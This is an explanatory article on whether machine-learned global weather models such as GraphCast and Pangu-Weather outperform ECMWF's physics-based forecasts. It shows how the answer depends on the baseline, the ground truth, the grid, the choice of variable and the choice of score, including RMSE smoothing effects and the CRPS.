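# Do learned weather models beat operational physics-based forecasts? How the answer depends on the baseline, the ground truth and the variable

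## How the two kinds of forecast are made and compared

Medium-range forecasts predict the weather from about one day to two weeks ahead, usually for the whole globe. Weather services have long made them with physics-based models, which solve the equations of the atmosphere numerically (a method called numerical weather prediction). Since 2022, learned models have become a serious alternative. They also step the atmosphere forward in time, but use rules that machine learning has fitted to decades of past weather.

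Both kinds of forecast are usually compared with those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation whose physics-based forecasts have long been reputed to be the world's best. On 25 February 2025, ECMWF put its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into daily operation beside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) (ECMWF, 2025).

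Weather forecasts are limited to about two weeks because the atmosphere amplifies small errors in the estimate of today's weather until they swamp the forecast. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark for global forecasts, cites estimates that the hard limit for mid-latitude weather is around 15 days and the practical limit is around 10. By those estimates, better models would close about half of the five-day gap, and better estimates of the starting conditions would close the other half.

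### From observations to a physics-based forecast

A forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. This estimate draws on millions of observations from satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys and weather stations, which cover the globe unevenly, arrive at irregular times and each have their own error. A forecast model needs a value for every variable at every point of its grid, so forecasters fill the gaps with a short forecast from a few hours earlier, called the "background". The background already carries information from previous rounds of observations (Dahoui, English and colleagues, *Behind every forecast*, 2026).

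Data assimilation combines the background with new observations to produce the analysis, a gridded best estimate of the atmosphere at one moment. The principle is a weighted average. Suppose the background at some place is 14 °C and a thermometer there reads 16 °C. If the two have independent errors of the same typical size, the best combination is 15 °C. If the thermometer's typical error is half as large as the background's, the best combination is 15.6 °C. ECMWF's method, four-dimensional variational data assimilation (4D-Var), does something similar for the whole globe at once, using the observations listed in ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026). 4D-Var looks for the starting state from which a short model run best fits all the observations in a window of several hours, without straying further from the background than the background's likely error allows.

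An analysis is therefore partly a product of the model. It follows observations closely where they are dense but relies more on the background where they are sparse, so it picks up the model's systematic errors there. Two centres, or two versions of one centre's model, will produce slightly different analyses of the same moment.

The physics-based model starts from the analysis. It divides the atmosphere into grid cells and applies the equations of fluid flow and thermodynamics to each cell, advancing a few minutes at a time until the end of the forecast. Clouds and many other processes are too small for the grid, so modellers approximate their effect on each cell with formulas called parameterizations. These are a persistent source of error, and much of the forecast of near-surface weather depends on them.

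### HRES and the ensemble

ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, HRES, is a single run of this kind on a grid with points about 9 km apart (0.1 degrees of latitude and longitude) and 137 levels from the ground upward. The runs that start at 00 and 12 UTC (Coordinated Universal Time) extend to 10 days, and those that start at 06 and 18 UTC stop after 3.75 days. Users receive the forecast between 5.75 and 7 hours after the nominal start time, because the assimilation and the run take time. Rasp and colleagues chose HRES as their main baseline because meteorologists typically regard it as the best global medium-range forecast on standard scores. Most developers of learned models have made the same choice.

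A single run does not show how uncertain its forecast is. ECMWF therefore also runs an ensemble, ENS, which has 50 perturbed members and one unperturbed control. Each perturbed member starts from a slightly different state, within the range of the analysis errors, and random changes to the model's parameterizations add further spread. The members run out to 15 days. If 20 of the 50 perturbed members forecast a gale in a town on day six, a simple estimate of the chance of a gale there is 40 percent. The ENS mean is the average of the members at each grid point. It is a single forecast, like HRES, but when the members place a storm in different spots, the mean contains a broad, weak storm that no member forecast.

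ECMWF has recently stopped using the name HRES, which its forecast user guide now describes as an obsolete term for the ensemble control (*Medium Range Ensemble*). The ensemble ran on a coarser grid of 0.2 degrees until a 2023 upgrade brought it to the resolution of HRES. With Cycle 49r1 of the IFS (a cycle is a version of the model), HRES and the ensemble control became identical, according to ECMWF's *Description of the upgrade*. Cycle 50r1, launched on 12 May 2026, removed the duplicate run (ECMWF, 2026). Most published comparisons with learned models predate this change and use HRES as the baseline.

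### ERA5 and the learned models

A learned model needs a long, consistent record of the weather. ECMWF's archive of daily analyses is long but not consistent, because the centre upgrades its model once or twice a year, and an analysis from 1995 comes from a very different system than one from 2015. A reanalysis avoids this problem by assimilating the old observations again with one fixed system. ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, uses a version of the IFS from 2016 and provides hourly states of the atmosphere from January 1940 to the present on 137 levels, with grid points 31 km apart. The observing network still changed over those decades, so ERA5 is less certain for early years than for recent ones.

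ERA5 runs about five days behind real time, so nobody can start today's forecast from it. Its successor, ERA6, has a 14 km grid. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues expect to publish the first ERA6 data towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*). Until then, ERA5 remains the main training set.

To train a model, the developer gives a neural network the ERA5 state at some moment, has it predict the state six hours later, and compares the prediction with the ERA5 state for that later time. An algorithm then adjusts the network's tens of millions of parameters to reduce the difference. After many passes over about 40 years of such pairs, the network can make usable six-hour forecasts. For longer forecasts, it takes each output as its next input, which is called rolling the model forward, or autoregression. Errors carry over because each step starts from the imperfect output of the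 one before, and the two models that appear most often in the comparisons handle this differently.

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, forecasts in six-hour steps, so a 10-day forecast takes forty steps. Its input is the current state and the state six hours earlier, on a grid of 0.25 degrees, or about 28 km at the equator. Each of the 1,038,240 grid points has 227 variables: six quantities, such as temperature, humidity and wind, at each of 37 pressure levels, and five at the surface (temperature at 2 metres, the two components of the wind at 10 metres, sea-level pressure and precipitation). The network transfers this input to a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe, exchanges information between neighbouring and distant points through 16 layers, and converts the result back to the grid as a change to add to the latest state. To keep errors from accumulating, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez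 and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, trained the model on chains of its own steps. They minimised the squared difference from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, at first over one step and by the end over twelve, or three days. Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's specialised chips. One such chip then produces a 10-day forecast in under a minute, while a 15-day run of ECMWF's model at 9 km takes about 52 minutes on 64 computers with 128 processor cores each.

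Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, reduces the number of steps instead. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, trained four networks on the same 39 years of ERA5, one each for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. For any forecast the system uses the largest steps that fit. A 56-hour forecast takes two steps of 24 hours, one of 6 and two of 1, and a 7-day forecast takes seven steps where a six-hour model needs 28. The grid is the same as GraphCast's, but the state is smaller, with 69 variables (five quantities at 13 pressure levels and four at the surface), and does not include rain. The design treats height as a third dimension, so that the network can learn how the layers of the atmosphere affect one another. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring hours can come from different networks, which is a drawback. The forecast for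 hour 24 is a single step, while the forecast for hour 23 is a chain of six shorter ones, and nothing ensures a smooth transition between them.

The learned models in published comparisons with HRES still depend on physics-based forecasting. A physics-based model helped to make their training data, and they start each forecast from an analysis. In research tests this is often ERA5, but daily forecasts have to start from an operational analysis, as those of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two other outside models did at ECMWF until May 2026 (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026, *Farewell to the external AI models*). Because operational analyses differ somewhat from ERA5, some developers fine-tune their models with a second, shorter round of training on recent operational analyses. Version 1.1 of AIFS, for example, was fine-tuned on analyses from January 2016 to January 2023. ECMWF now runs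 a prototype, AI-DOP, that would remove the dependence on physics-based forecasting. It learns from observations alone and starts each forecast from the latest 30 hours of them, without an analysis, but so far it uses only a limited part of the available observations.

### Scoring a forecast

Lead time is the time between a forecast's start and the moment it describes. A forecast that starts at 00 UTC on Monday and describes 00 UTC on Thursday has a lead time of three days. (The first paper on Pangu-Weather instead uses the term for the length of a single model step.) Each score is for one lead time and one variable, because errors grow with each day and differ in kind and unit between variables. Tests usually cover a full year. WeatherBench 2 used 2020, with forecasts starting at 00 and 12 UTC every day, 732 in total.

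The next step is to turn a map of errors into one number. On a grid of latitude and longitude a plain average would go badly wrong. Every circle of latitude on the 0.25-degree grid has 1,440 points, which lie 28 km apart at the equator and only about 120 metres apart on the circle next to the pole, so a plain average would count the polar regions many times over. The remedy is to weight each point by the area of its cell. For a cell in row *i* whose lower and upper edges lie at latitudes θᵢˡ and θᵢᵘ, the weight is

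$$w(i)=\frac{\sin\theta_i^{u}-\sin\theta_i^{l}}{\frac{1}{I}\sum_{k=1}^{I}\left(\sin\theta_k^{u}-\sin\theta_k^{l}\right)}$$

where *I* is the number of rows. The denominator is the average over all rows, so the weights themselves average to one. A cell at 60 degrees north counts half as much as a cell at the equator. Half of the total weight falls between 30 degrees south and 30 degrees north, and about 70 percent of it over the sea, which is worth remembering when a global score stands in for the weather where people live.

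Models also differ in grid resolution. Rasp and colleagues therefore average every forecast, and the data they score it against, onto a common 1.5-degree grid, on which one cell covers 36 cells of GraphCast's grid. This avoids penalizing coarser models for lacking detail that their grids cannot represent, but it also hides whatever a finer model gets right below that scale.

Two measures of error recur in nearly every comparison. Bias is the average of forecast minus truth at one place over all the test dates, with the sign kept:

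$$\text{Bias}_{i,j}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(f_{t,i,j}-o_{t,i,j}\right)$$

Here *f* is the forecast, *o* the ground truth (the data that stand for what happened), *t* the date, *T* the number of dates, and *i* and *j* the row and column of the grid point. The root mean squared error, RMSE, squares each difference before averaging, over dates and over the whole grid with its *J* columns, and takes the square root at the end:

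$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{TIJ}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{J}w(i)\left(f_{t,i,j}-o_{t,i,j}\right)^2}$$

RMSE is in the unit of the variable, degrees for temperature and metres per second for wind, and lower is better. A forecast that is 2 °C too warm one day and 2 °C too cold the next has an RMSE of 2 °C and a bias of zero. A forecast that is 2 °C too warm on both days has the same RMSE but a bias of 2 °C. The second forecast is more useful because subtracting 2 °C removes the error.

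An RMSE of 2 °C is hard to judge alone, because it would be excellent for some places and lead times and poor for others. A skill score puts it in proportion to the error of a reference forecast:

$$\text{skill score}=1-\frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of the reference forecast}}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the reference scores 0, and a worse one goes negative. The reference can be a rival such as HRES, or it can be climatology, the usual weather for the place and time of year. Suppose, with invented figures, that at five days model A has an RMSE of 1.8 °C, HRES 2.0 °C and climatology 3.6 °C. Model A then scores

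- against HRES: 1 − 1.8/2.0 = 0.10
- against climatology: 1 − 1.8/3.6 = 0.50

The original papers may use the opposite sign from the one used here. Lam and colleagues define their skill score as GraphCast's RMSE minus that of HRES, divided by that of HRES, so a 10 percent advantage for GraphCast appears as −0.10.

### The choices behind "model A beats HRES"

A claim that a learned model beats a physics-based one depends on several choices. The score determines how heavily each error counts and whether the comparison is between single forecasts, as with RMSE, or between whole probability distributions, as with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The baseline may be HRES as ECMWF issued it, the ENS mean, or a physics-based forecast after post-processing, the statistical correction of raw model output. A skill score against climatology also depends on the years and season used to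 define "usual" weather. The ground truth may be ERA5, the operational analysis or station measurements, and the two forecasts may have started from different analyses. The variable may be temperature, wind, pressure or rain near the ground, or a quantity several kilometres up. Finally, the average may include every day of a test year or only the heat waves, cold spells and storms for which people most need a warning.

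## What Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and the WeatherBench 2 benchmark reported

Most of the early evidence that learned models forecast better than physics-based ones came from the Pangu-Weather paper, the GraphCast paper and the WeatherBench 2 benchmark, which scored both models with one method. They tested forecasts for 2018 and 2020. Since then, ECMWF has repeatedly upgraded its physics-based model, and newer learned models have appeared, but later comparisons still use their variables and methods. The headline figures from the three publications give little direct information about weather near the ground.

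### Pangu-Weather

Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) claimed in *Pangu-Weather* that a learned model had for the first time outperformed the best physics-based forecasts on every variable, at every lead time from one hour to one week. They tested it on 2018, a year outside its training data, against ECMWF's operational IFS and FourCastNet, an earlier learned model that had fallen short of the IFS. Near the ground, they compared temperature at 2 metres and the west–east and south–north components of the wind at 10 metres. The table shows the RMSE for temperature and the west–east wind. The south–north wind gave almost the same result.

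| Variable | Lead time | IFS | FourCastNet | Pangu-Weather | Pangu-Weather relative to IFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-metre temperature (°C) | 3 days | 1.34 | 1.39 | 1.05 | −22% |
| 2-metre temperature (°C) | 5 days | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.53 | −13% |
| 10-metre west–east wind (m/s) | 3 days | 1.94 | 2.24 | 1.61 | −17% |
| 10-metre west–east wind (m/s) | 5 days | 2.90 | 3.41 | 2.53 | −13% |

Bi and colleagues also expressed the advantage as a "forecast time gain", the difference in lead time at which two forecasts reach the same error. The gain was about 18 hours for the near-surface variables, so a Pangu-Weather forecast for three days and 18 hours ahead was roughly as accurate as an IFS forecast for three days ahead. They wrote that the advantage grew with lead time, but the temperature advantage over the IFS shrank from 0.29 °C at three days to 0.22 °C at five.

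The IFS figures in the table have a weak source. ECMWF's data service was unavailable from September to November 2022, so the team read the IFS's near-surface errors off graphs in the FourCastNet paper. To match that paper's sampling, they started temperature forecasts only every nine days, about 40 in the year, and wind forecasts every two days.

Two checks suggest that this did not create the result. When the team started forecasts every six hours, Pangu-Weather's temperature errors barely changed, to 1.06 °C at three days and 1.52 °C at five. On the much coarser grid of the first WeatherBench, which had its own published IFS scores, the three- and five-day temperature errors were 1.35 and 1.77 °C for the IFS and 1.04 and 1.51 °C for Pangu-Weather. The lead over the IFS in 2018 was probably real on this measure, although its exact size is uncertain.

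The table omits sea-level pressure because the preprint contains no numerical comparison for it. Pangu-Weather forecasts the variable, but the team could not obtain the matching ECMWF data. They still believed their forecast was the best available, partly because models that did better on the other surface variables in earlier work had also done better on pressure. Their second reason was that Pangu-Weather had tracked tropical cyclones more accurately than HRES, using a method that looks for the lowest pressure. This reason is weak because tracking tests the location of the minimum, not its depth. The team reported that Pangu-Weather's central pressures were often 50 hectopascals (hPa) too high.

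The version published in *Nature* in July 2023 also leaves sea-level pressure out of its main comparison, which covers seven upper-air variables and three near the ground. Bi and colleagues report a typical advantage over the IFS of 10 percent in RMSE and 10 to 15 hours in forecast time. They also narrowed their earlier claim, saying that Pangu-Weather gave better results "on reanalysis data" for "all tested variables", and listed the difference between reanalysis and real-world observations as a limitation.

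The Pangu-Weather preprint compares the model with HRES only in its cyclone tests, where it calls HRES "a stronger competitor", although people often summarise the work as "Pangu-Weather beats HRES". The IFS forecasts for the upper air came from TIGGE, a public archive of ensemble forecasts from several weather centres.

### GraphCast and the 1,380 targets

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on 1,380 targets in 2018. In their most quoted result, GraphCast had the lower RMSE on 90.3 percent of them. A target is one variable at one height and one lead time. The heights are pressure levels, which are surfaces of constant air pressure. Pressure falls with height, from about 1,000 hPa near sea level to 500 hPa at roughly 5.5 km and 50 hPa at roughly 20 km.

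The count works as follows. Five upper-air variables (temperature, humidity, the two components of the wind, and geopotential, which measures the height of a pressure level) at 13 levels make 65 combinations. Four surface variables (2-metre temperature, the two components of the 10-metre wind, and sea-level pressure) bring the total to 69. Each has 20 lead times, one every 12 hours up to ten days:

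$$(5\times 13+4)\times 20=1{,}380$$

The surface supplies only 4 × 20 = 80 of these targets, or 5.8 percent. Half of those 80 are for wind, because each component counts separately, and none are for rain, because ERA5's rainfall has known biases. GraphCast could have lost to HRES on every surface target and still won up to 94 percent of the total, so the headline figure does not show which model is better near the ground. The surface counted for more in training than in the scorecard, with the five surface variables carrying 19 percent of the total weight in the training objective and 2-metre temperature alone carrying 14 percent.

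Two further figures imply that GraphCast was significantly better than HRES (at the 5 percent level) on at least 77 of the 80 surface targets. GraphCast did worst in the stratosphere, the layer that begins 10 to 17 km up. When Lam and colleagues left out the 50 hPa level, GraphCast was significantly better on 96.9 percent of the remaining 1,280 targets. When they also left out 100 hPa, the share rose to 99.7 percent of 1,180, which leaves three or four targets without a significant win. One of them was the 12-hour forecast of temperature at 300 hPa, about 9 km up, so at most three were at the surface.

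RMSE favours smooth forecasts, so blurring could explain part of GraphCast's lead. But GraphCast still did better on 88.0 percent of all targets after the team blurred both models' forecasts to minimise their RMSE.

### GraphCast's results near the ground

At the surface, GraphCast was clearly worse only for 2-metre temperature at 12 hours. Lam and colleagues tested each difference with a *t* statistic, which is the average difference between the two models' errors divided by the uncertainty of that average. Negative values mean GraphCast had the lower error, and values beyond about ±2 are statistically significant.

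| Variable | *t* at 12 hours | *t* at 2 days | *t* at 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-metre temperature | +2.1 | −23.4 | −3.4 |
| 10-metre wind, west–east | −175 | −156 | −29.9 |
| 10-metre wind, south–north | −281 | −160 | −28.8 |
| Sea-level pressure | −82.4 | −41.2 | −12.0 |

These values measure the strength of evidence for a difference, and a large *t* can go with a modest advantage. GraphCast's error for geopotential at 500 hPa, the paper's lead example, was about 7 to 14 percent lower than that of HRES. For wind and pressure near the ground, GraphCast's advantage in 2018 was highly significant at all three lead times. Temperature was closer, with HRES barely ahead at 12 hours, GraphCast far ahead at two days, and GraphCast's advantage smaller but still significant at ten days.

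Which model did better also varied by region. On maps of the 2018 errors, HRES had the lower error for 2-metre temperature near the poles and over many land areas, and for several near-surface variables over high ground. GraphCast generally caught up in these places at longer lead times, but its local temperature biases were on average larger than those of HRES from about day four. Because most of the weight in a global score lies over the sea, a model can have the lower global error for 2-metre temperature but a higher error in many of the places where people live.

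The comparison between GraphCast and Pangu-Weather is simpler, because both models started from the same ERA5 states and Lam and colleagues scored both against ERA5. GraphCast had the lower RMSE on 99.2 percent of 252 targets, including every surface target. Pangu-Weather did better on only two, both for geopotential at 500 hPa in the first 12 hours. GraphCast's near-surface errors were around 10 to 20 percent lower in the first several days and about 7 to 10 percent lower after that.

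### How WeatherBench 2 compares the models

The two papers use different test dates, start times and baselines, so their numbers can't be compared directly. They also average errors differently, since Lam and colleagues took the square root for each forecast before averaging over the year, while the more usual RMSE takes it after averaging. Rasp and colleagues found that this changes scores by less than 2 percent on average. WeatherBench 2 removes such differences by scoring every model with the same code, for the same 732 start times in 2020, on the same 1.5-degree grid.

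WeatherBench 2's summary scorecard has eight headline variables. Four are in the upper air (geopotential at 500 hPa, temperature at 850 hPa, humidity at 700 hPa and wind at 850 hPa) and four are at the surface (2-metre temperature, 10-metre wind speed, sea-level pressure and 24-hour rainfall). Surface variables make up half of the scorecard, compared with 6 percent of GraphCast's targets. All are scored by RMSE except rainfall, which has a score based on dry, light and heavy categories. The online version, Google Research's *Headline scorecards (2020)*, shows each model's RMSE relative to HRES. It scores the operational forecasts against ECMWF's analysis and all other models against ERA5.

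WeatherBench 2 also differs from the GraphCast paper in scoring wind speed instead of the two wind components. Rasp and colleagues found that GraphCast's wind speeds were too low on average, increasingly so at longer lead times, although neither component showed this bias. Pangu-Weather did not have this problem.

WeatherBench 2's start times slightly favour the learned models. ERA5's analysis for 00 or 12 UTC uses observations from up to nine hours after that time, while the operational analysis that HRES starts from uses only those from the first three hours. A model that starts from ERA5 at those times therefore has information from further into the forecast period than HRES does. Lam and colleagues had avoided this by starting GraphCast at 06 and 18 UTC, when ERA5 also looks only three hours ahead, and they found that the longer window lowered GraphCast's RMSE by up to 5 percent. Rasp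 and colleagues chose 00 and 12 UTC anyway, mainly because ECMWF's ensemble forecasts were available to them only for those times. A learned model's lead of a few percent over HRES in WeatherBench 2 could therefore come from the starting data alone.

### One year on a coarse grid

Forecast errors on neighbouring days resemble each other, so a year's 730 forecasts provide much less evidence than 730 independent ones would. In the GraphCast paper, the 730 comparisons of 2-metre temperature were equivalent to only about 39 independent ones at 12 hours and about 250 at ten days. That is enough to establish a consistent advantage in a global average, but it only weakly supports a narrow result such as HRES's small lead on temperature at 12 hours.

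Rasp and colleagues also scored the models on 2018 and found only small changes in their relative performance, which suggests that the overall ranking did not depend on the weather of 2020. Results from smaller samples within the year are less reliable. Siberia had a persistent heat wave in 2020, and every model was too cold there, which would look like a permanent regional bias with only that year's data. Evaluating forecasts of rare events such as hurricanes and heat waves requires more than one year of data.

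Some years are easier to forecast than others, so a model with 1.45 °C in another year is not necessarily better than Pangu-Weather with 1.53 °C in 2018. Learned models also change over time, as the IFS does, and improve when their developers retrain them on recent data. Lam and colleagues tested four versions of GraphCast on 2021, and the version with training data up to 2020 generally did better than the version whose data stopped in 2017. In the benchmark, GraphCast had training data up to 2019 and Pangu-Weather only up to 2017, so the age of the data may explain part of the gap between them.

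Rasp and colleagues list models with grids from 0.1 degrees, for HRES, to 1.4 degrees, and compare them on a common grid. Each cell of that grid is about 167 km wide at the equator and covers 225 HRES cells. If a forecast is 2 °C too warm in the valleys of a cell and 2 °C too cold in the surrounding hills, which cover an equal area, the cell average is exactly right and the benchmark records no error. Averaging also mostly removes sea breezes, mountain winds and the edges of cities.

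Absolute errors therefore depend strongly on the grid, but Rasp and colleagues report that the differences between models stay consistent at other resolutions, so the choice of grid is unlikely to change which model has the lowest global RMSE. Rasp and colleagues warn against concluding from this that higher resolution brings no benefit.

### The scorecard for temperature, wind and pressure

Rasp and colleagues found that the leading learned models, including Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, scored well against HRES on RMSE for 2020, and the results were similar to those in the models' own papers. Versions that started from ECMWF's operational analysis scored very similarly to those that started from ERA5.

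WeatherBench 2 also compared the models with the ENS mean, which neither paper had used in its main comparison. The ENS mean had a lower RMSE than HRES after about two days for pressure and temperature, and after about 12 hours for wind. The single-forecast learned models had lower errors than the ENS mean for the first three to six days, depending on the variable. After that, the ENS mean had the lowest error.

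The comparison for 2-metre temperature is unreliable in the first hours of the forecast. In 2020 the ensemble still ran on a 0.2-degree grid, while the analysis used as its ground truth had a 0.1-degree grid. This mismatch gave the ENS mean a noticeable error at the start of the forecast, even after averaging to 1.5 degrees.

Other developers have since adopted the same set-up. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* uses the same 732 starts and grid to evaluate NeuralGCM, a model that combines a physics-based core with learned components. The paper uses ENS instead of HRES as its reference forecast, because ENS performs best at most lead times.

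## What the score rewards: squared error, smooth forecasts and the potential CRPS

Almost every figure in the comparisons so far is an RMSE. This score favors smooth forecasts because the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, which may be weather that cannot occur. Learned models trained on this kind of error produce smoother maps than physics-based models, and critics have argued that some of their lead over HRES comes only from smoothness. Researchers have since tested the models with scores on which smoothing brings little or no gain, and GraphCast still beats HRES, though by less on some tests.

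### Why the average has the lowest squared error

Suppose a storm will bring a wind of 20 m/s to one of two neighbouring grid points, with equal chance for each, while the other point gets 10 m/s. A forecaster who picks one point for the storm is exactly right half the time and wrong by 10 m/s at both points the other half, so the mean squared error is 50 m²/s² and the RMSE is 7.1 m/s. A forecaster who predicts 15 m/s at both points is always wrong by 5 m/s, so the RMSE is 5.0 m/s. The second forecast scores much better even though it never predicts the storm's 20 m/s wind.

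The same holds for any uncertain outcome *Y* with mean *μ*. The expected squared error of a forecast *x* is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x-Y)^2\right]=(x-\mu)^2+\text{Var}(Y)$$

The forecaster cannot change the variance, so *x* = *μ* minimizes the expected squared error. Expected absolute error is smallest at the median. In the storm example, every value from 10 to 20 m/s gives the same expected absolute error. When the possible outcomes are spread symmetrically, the median equals the mean, so training on absolute error also tends to produce smooth forecasts.

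Meteorologists call the problem the "double penalty". As *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) explains, a forecast with a storm in the wrong place counts as wrong twice, once where the storm was missing and once where it should not have been. The penalty is much heavier for small features. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives a formula for a wave of amplitude *A* that repeats ℓ times around the globe and that a forecast has shifted by an angle Δθ:

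$$\text{MSE}=A^2\left[1-\cos(\ell\,\Delta\theta)\right]$$

Shifting a wave of amplitude *A* by 50 km gives a mean squared error of *A*² if the wave is 200 km long, but less than a thousandth of *A*² if it is 8,000 km long. A forecast that leaves the wave out has an error of *A*²/2, so it scores better than the shifted wave once the shift exceeds a sixth of the wavelength, which is about 33 km for the short wave and over 1,300 km for the long one.

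Damping a feature without removing it can also lower the squared error. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* considers a simplified case in which the truth varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has standard deviation *σ* and correlation *ρ* with the truth. The expected squared error is then 1 + *σ*² − 2*ρσ*, which is lowest when *σ* = *ρ*. If the correlation is 0.8, a forecast with realistic variability (*σ* = 1) has an RMSE of 0.63, and damping it to *σ* = 0.8 lowers the RMSE by 5 percent, to 0.60. The gain is about 11 percent at a correlation of 0.6 and 29 percent at zero correlation, where the realistic forecast has √2 times the error of a flat one. In *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024) point to the same factor of √2 between the error of a perfect single forecast and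 that of the mean of a perfect ensemble at long lead times.

By these figures, damping gains little in the first few days, when the correlation for large weather systems is far above 0.6. ECMWF considers that a forecast below that level no longer places weather systems usefully. Towards the end of the useful range, as the correlation falls to 0.6, damping alone could produce a lead of about 10 percent.

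### How smooth the learned models are

*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) reports that Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on squared error, while Pangu-Weather's developers used absolute error. Both choices push a network's forecasts towards the middle of the possible outcomes, more strongly at longer lead times because the range of outcomes widens.

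Smoothing shows up in a power spectrum, which splits a map into waves of different lengths and shows how much of the variation each length contributes. Bonavita, who works at ECMWF, compared spectra for temperature and wind in the upper air. The spectrum of the physics-based forecast barely changed with lead time and stayed close to that of ERA5 down to wavelengths of about 200 km. Pangu-Weather's forecasts lost variation at wavelengths shorter than 500 to 700 km, and most of the loss occurred in the first 24 hours. Bonavita concluded that their effective resolution is nearer to 500–700 km than to the grid's 0.25 degrees.

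Rasp and colleagues found a similar pattern in several learned models. Most variables lost small-scale variation between six hours and three days, after which the spectra stayed nearly constant. The timing matches the 24 to 72 hours over which the developers had minimised the error. The ENS mean, however, keeps getting smoother as its members drift apart, which helps to explain why it has the lowest RMSE after several days. Learned models of this generation therefore do not behave exactly like an ensemble mean. Bonavita found that Pangu-Weather had less small-scale variation than the ENS mean at 12 to 24 hours, but more variation at the scale of whole weather systems at five days.

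The difference is hard to see on an ordinary weather map, but it matters for intense storms. In forecasts made 132 hours ahead for Typhoon Doksuri in July 2023, the lowest pressure was 986 hPa in Pangu-Weather and 957 hPa in the physics-based model, compared with an observed 944 hPa. Smoothing may not matter to a user who needs the expected temperature for next week's heating demand, but it may make a forecast much less useful for judging whether a severe storm is possible.

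### The objection to RMSE, and the blurring test

Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, explain why comparisons by RMSE may be unfair. Developers can train a learned model on the same score used to test it, whereas physics-based models have no such target. Brenowitz and colleagues point out that developers of physics-based models usually try to keep individual forecasts sharp, because an ensemble needs members that look like real weather.

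The ranking of rain forecasts can depend on the score. On WeatherBench 2's category-based score, HRES had the best rain forecasts in 2020, while smoother forecasts such as the ENS mean did worse. The order reversed when Rasp and colleagues scored the same forecasts by RMSE. Bonavita attributed learned models' good scores at least partly to the double penalty, but left open whether it was the main reason.

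Lam and colleagues anticipated the objection that GraphCast's lead came from smoothing, so they blurred both models' forecasts to see whether HRES would catch up. They split each forecast map into waves and multiplied each wavelength by a weight chosen to minimize squared error. They fitted separate weights for each model, variable, height and lead time on 2017 forecasts, then applied them to the 2018 test forecasts. HRES generally needed more blurring than GraphCast, whose forecasts were already somewhat smooth. The blurring narrowed the gap between the models but rarely changed which was better, and GraphCast's share of wins fell only from 90.3 to 88.0 percent.

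This is good evidence that smoothing alone does not explain most of GraphCast's wins, though the evidence is weaker for weather near the ground. The filter applies the same weights everywhere, so it cannot keep the predictable temperature contrast along a coast or a mountain range while blurring an unpredictable shower over flat land. Lam and colleagues note that this makes it less effective for 2-metre temperature, which is also the surface variable on which GraphCast and HRES were closest. A correction that varied by location might have helped HRES more.

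### Scoring a probability distribution with the CRPS

Blurring repairs the comparison while keeping squared error as the score. Another approach is to turn every forecast into a probability distribution and score the distribution. The usual score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For a forecast distribution with cumulative distribution function *F*, which gives the probability that the outcome is at most *z*, and an observed value *y*, it is

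$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{y}F(z)^2\,dz+\int_{y}^{\infty}\left(1-F(z)\right)^2dz=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

A perfect forecast would have *F*(*z*) = 0 for every threshold *z* below the outcome and *F*(*z*) = 1 from the outcome up, so the two integrals add up the squared errors of the forecast probabilities over all thresholds. In the second form, *X* and *X′* are independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread, so a forecaster gains nothing by pretending to be certain. The CRPS has the same unit as the variable, and lower is better. For a single forecast with no spread, it equals the absolute error.

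In the storm example, a forecaster who gives each point a 50 percent chance of 10 m/s and a 50 percent chance of 20 m/s has a CRPS of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 m/s, whichever point the storm hits. Picking one point for the storm or predicting 15 m/s at both points gives an average CRPS of 5 m/s. The 50/50 forecast scores best, and the smooth forecast no longer scores better than picking a point.

Gneiting and colleagues give another reason to prefer this kind of score. The best single forecast may be the mean, the median or a high percentile, depending on the score, and physics-based models are not designed to target a particular one. The CRPS is a proper score, so forecasters get the best expected result by reporting what they believe. All strictly proper scores reward the same thing, a distribution that is as narrow as possible while its stated probabilities remain reliable, and developers of physics-based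 ensembles already aim for this.

### Lagged ensembles

GraphCast and Pangu-Weather produce single forecasts, so researchers have to build distributions from them before using the CRPS. Brenowitz and colleagues did this with lagged ensembles, an idea from the 1980s. A lagged ensemble combines forecasts of the same moment that started at different times. Each of theirs had nine members, started 12 hours apart, from two days before the nominal start to two days after it. A weather service could not use such an ensemble, because some members start in the future, but the method works on any archive of past forecasts and can be applied to all models in the same way.

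They tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES on forecasts from January to October 2018, with ERA5 as the ground truth. Both learned models had lower RMSE than HRES on single forecasts, and GraphCast's advantage grew with lead time. The lagged ensembles of the three models had nearly the same CRPS, and Pangu-Weather's was the lowest for 500 hPa geopotential at many lead times. Compared with the others, GraphCast's ensembles had too little spread for their error.

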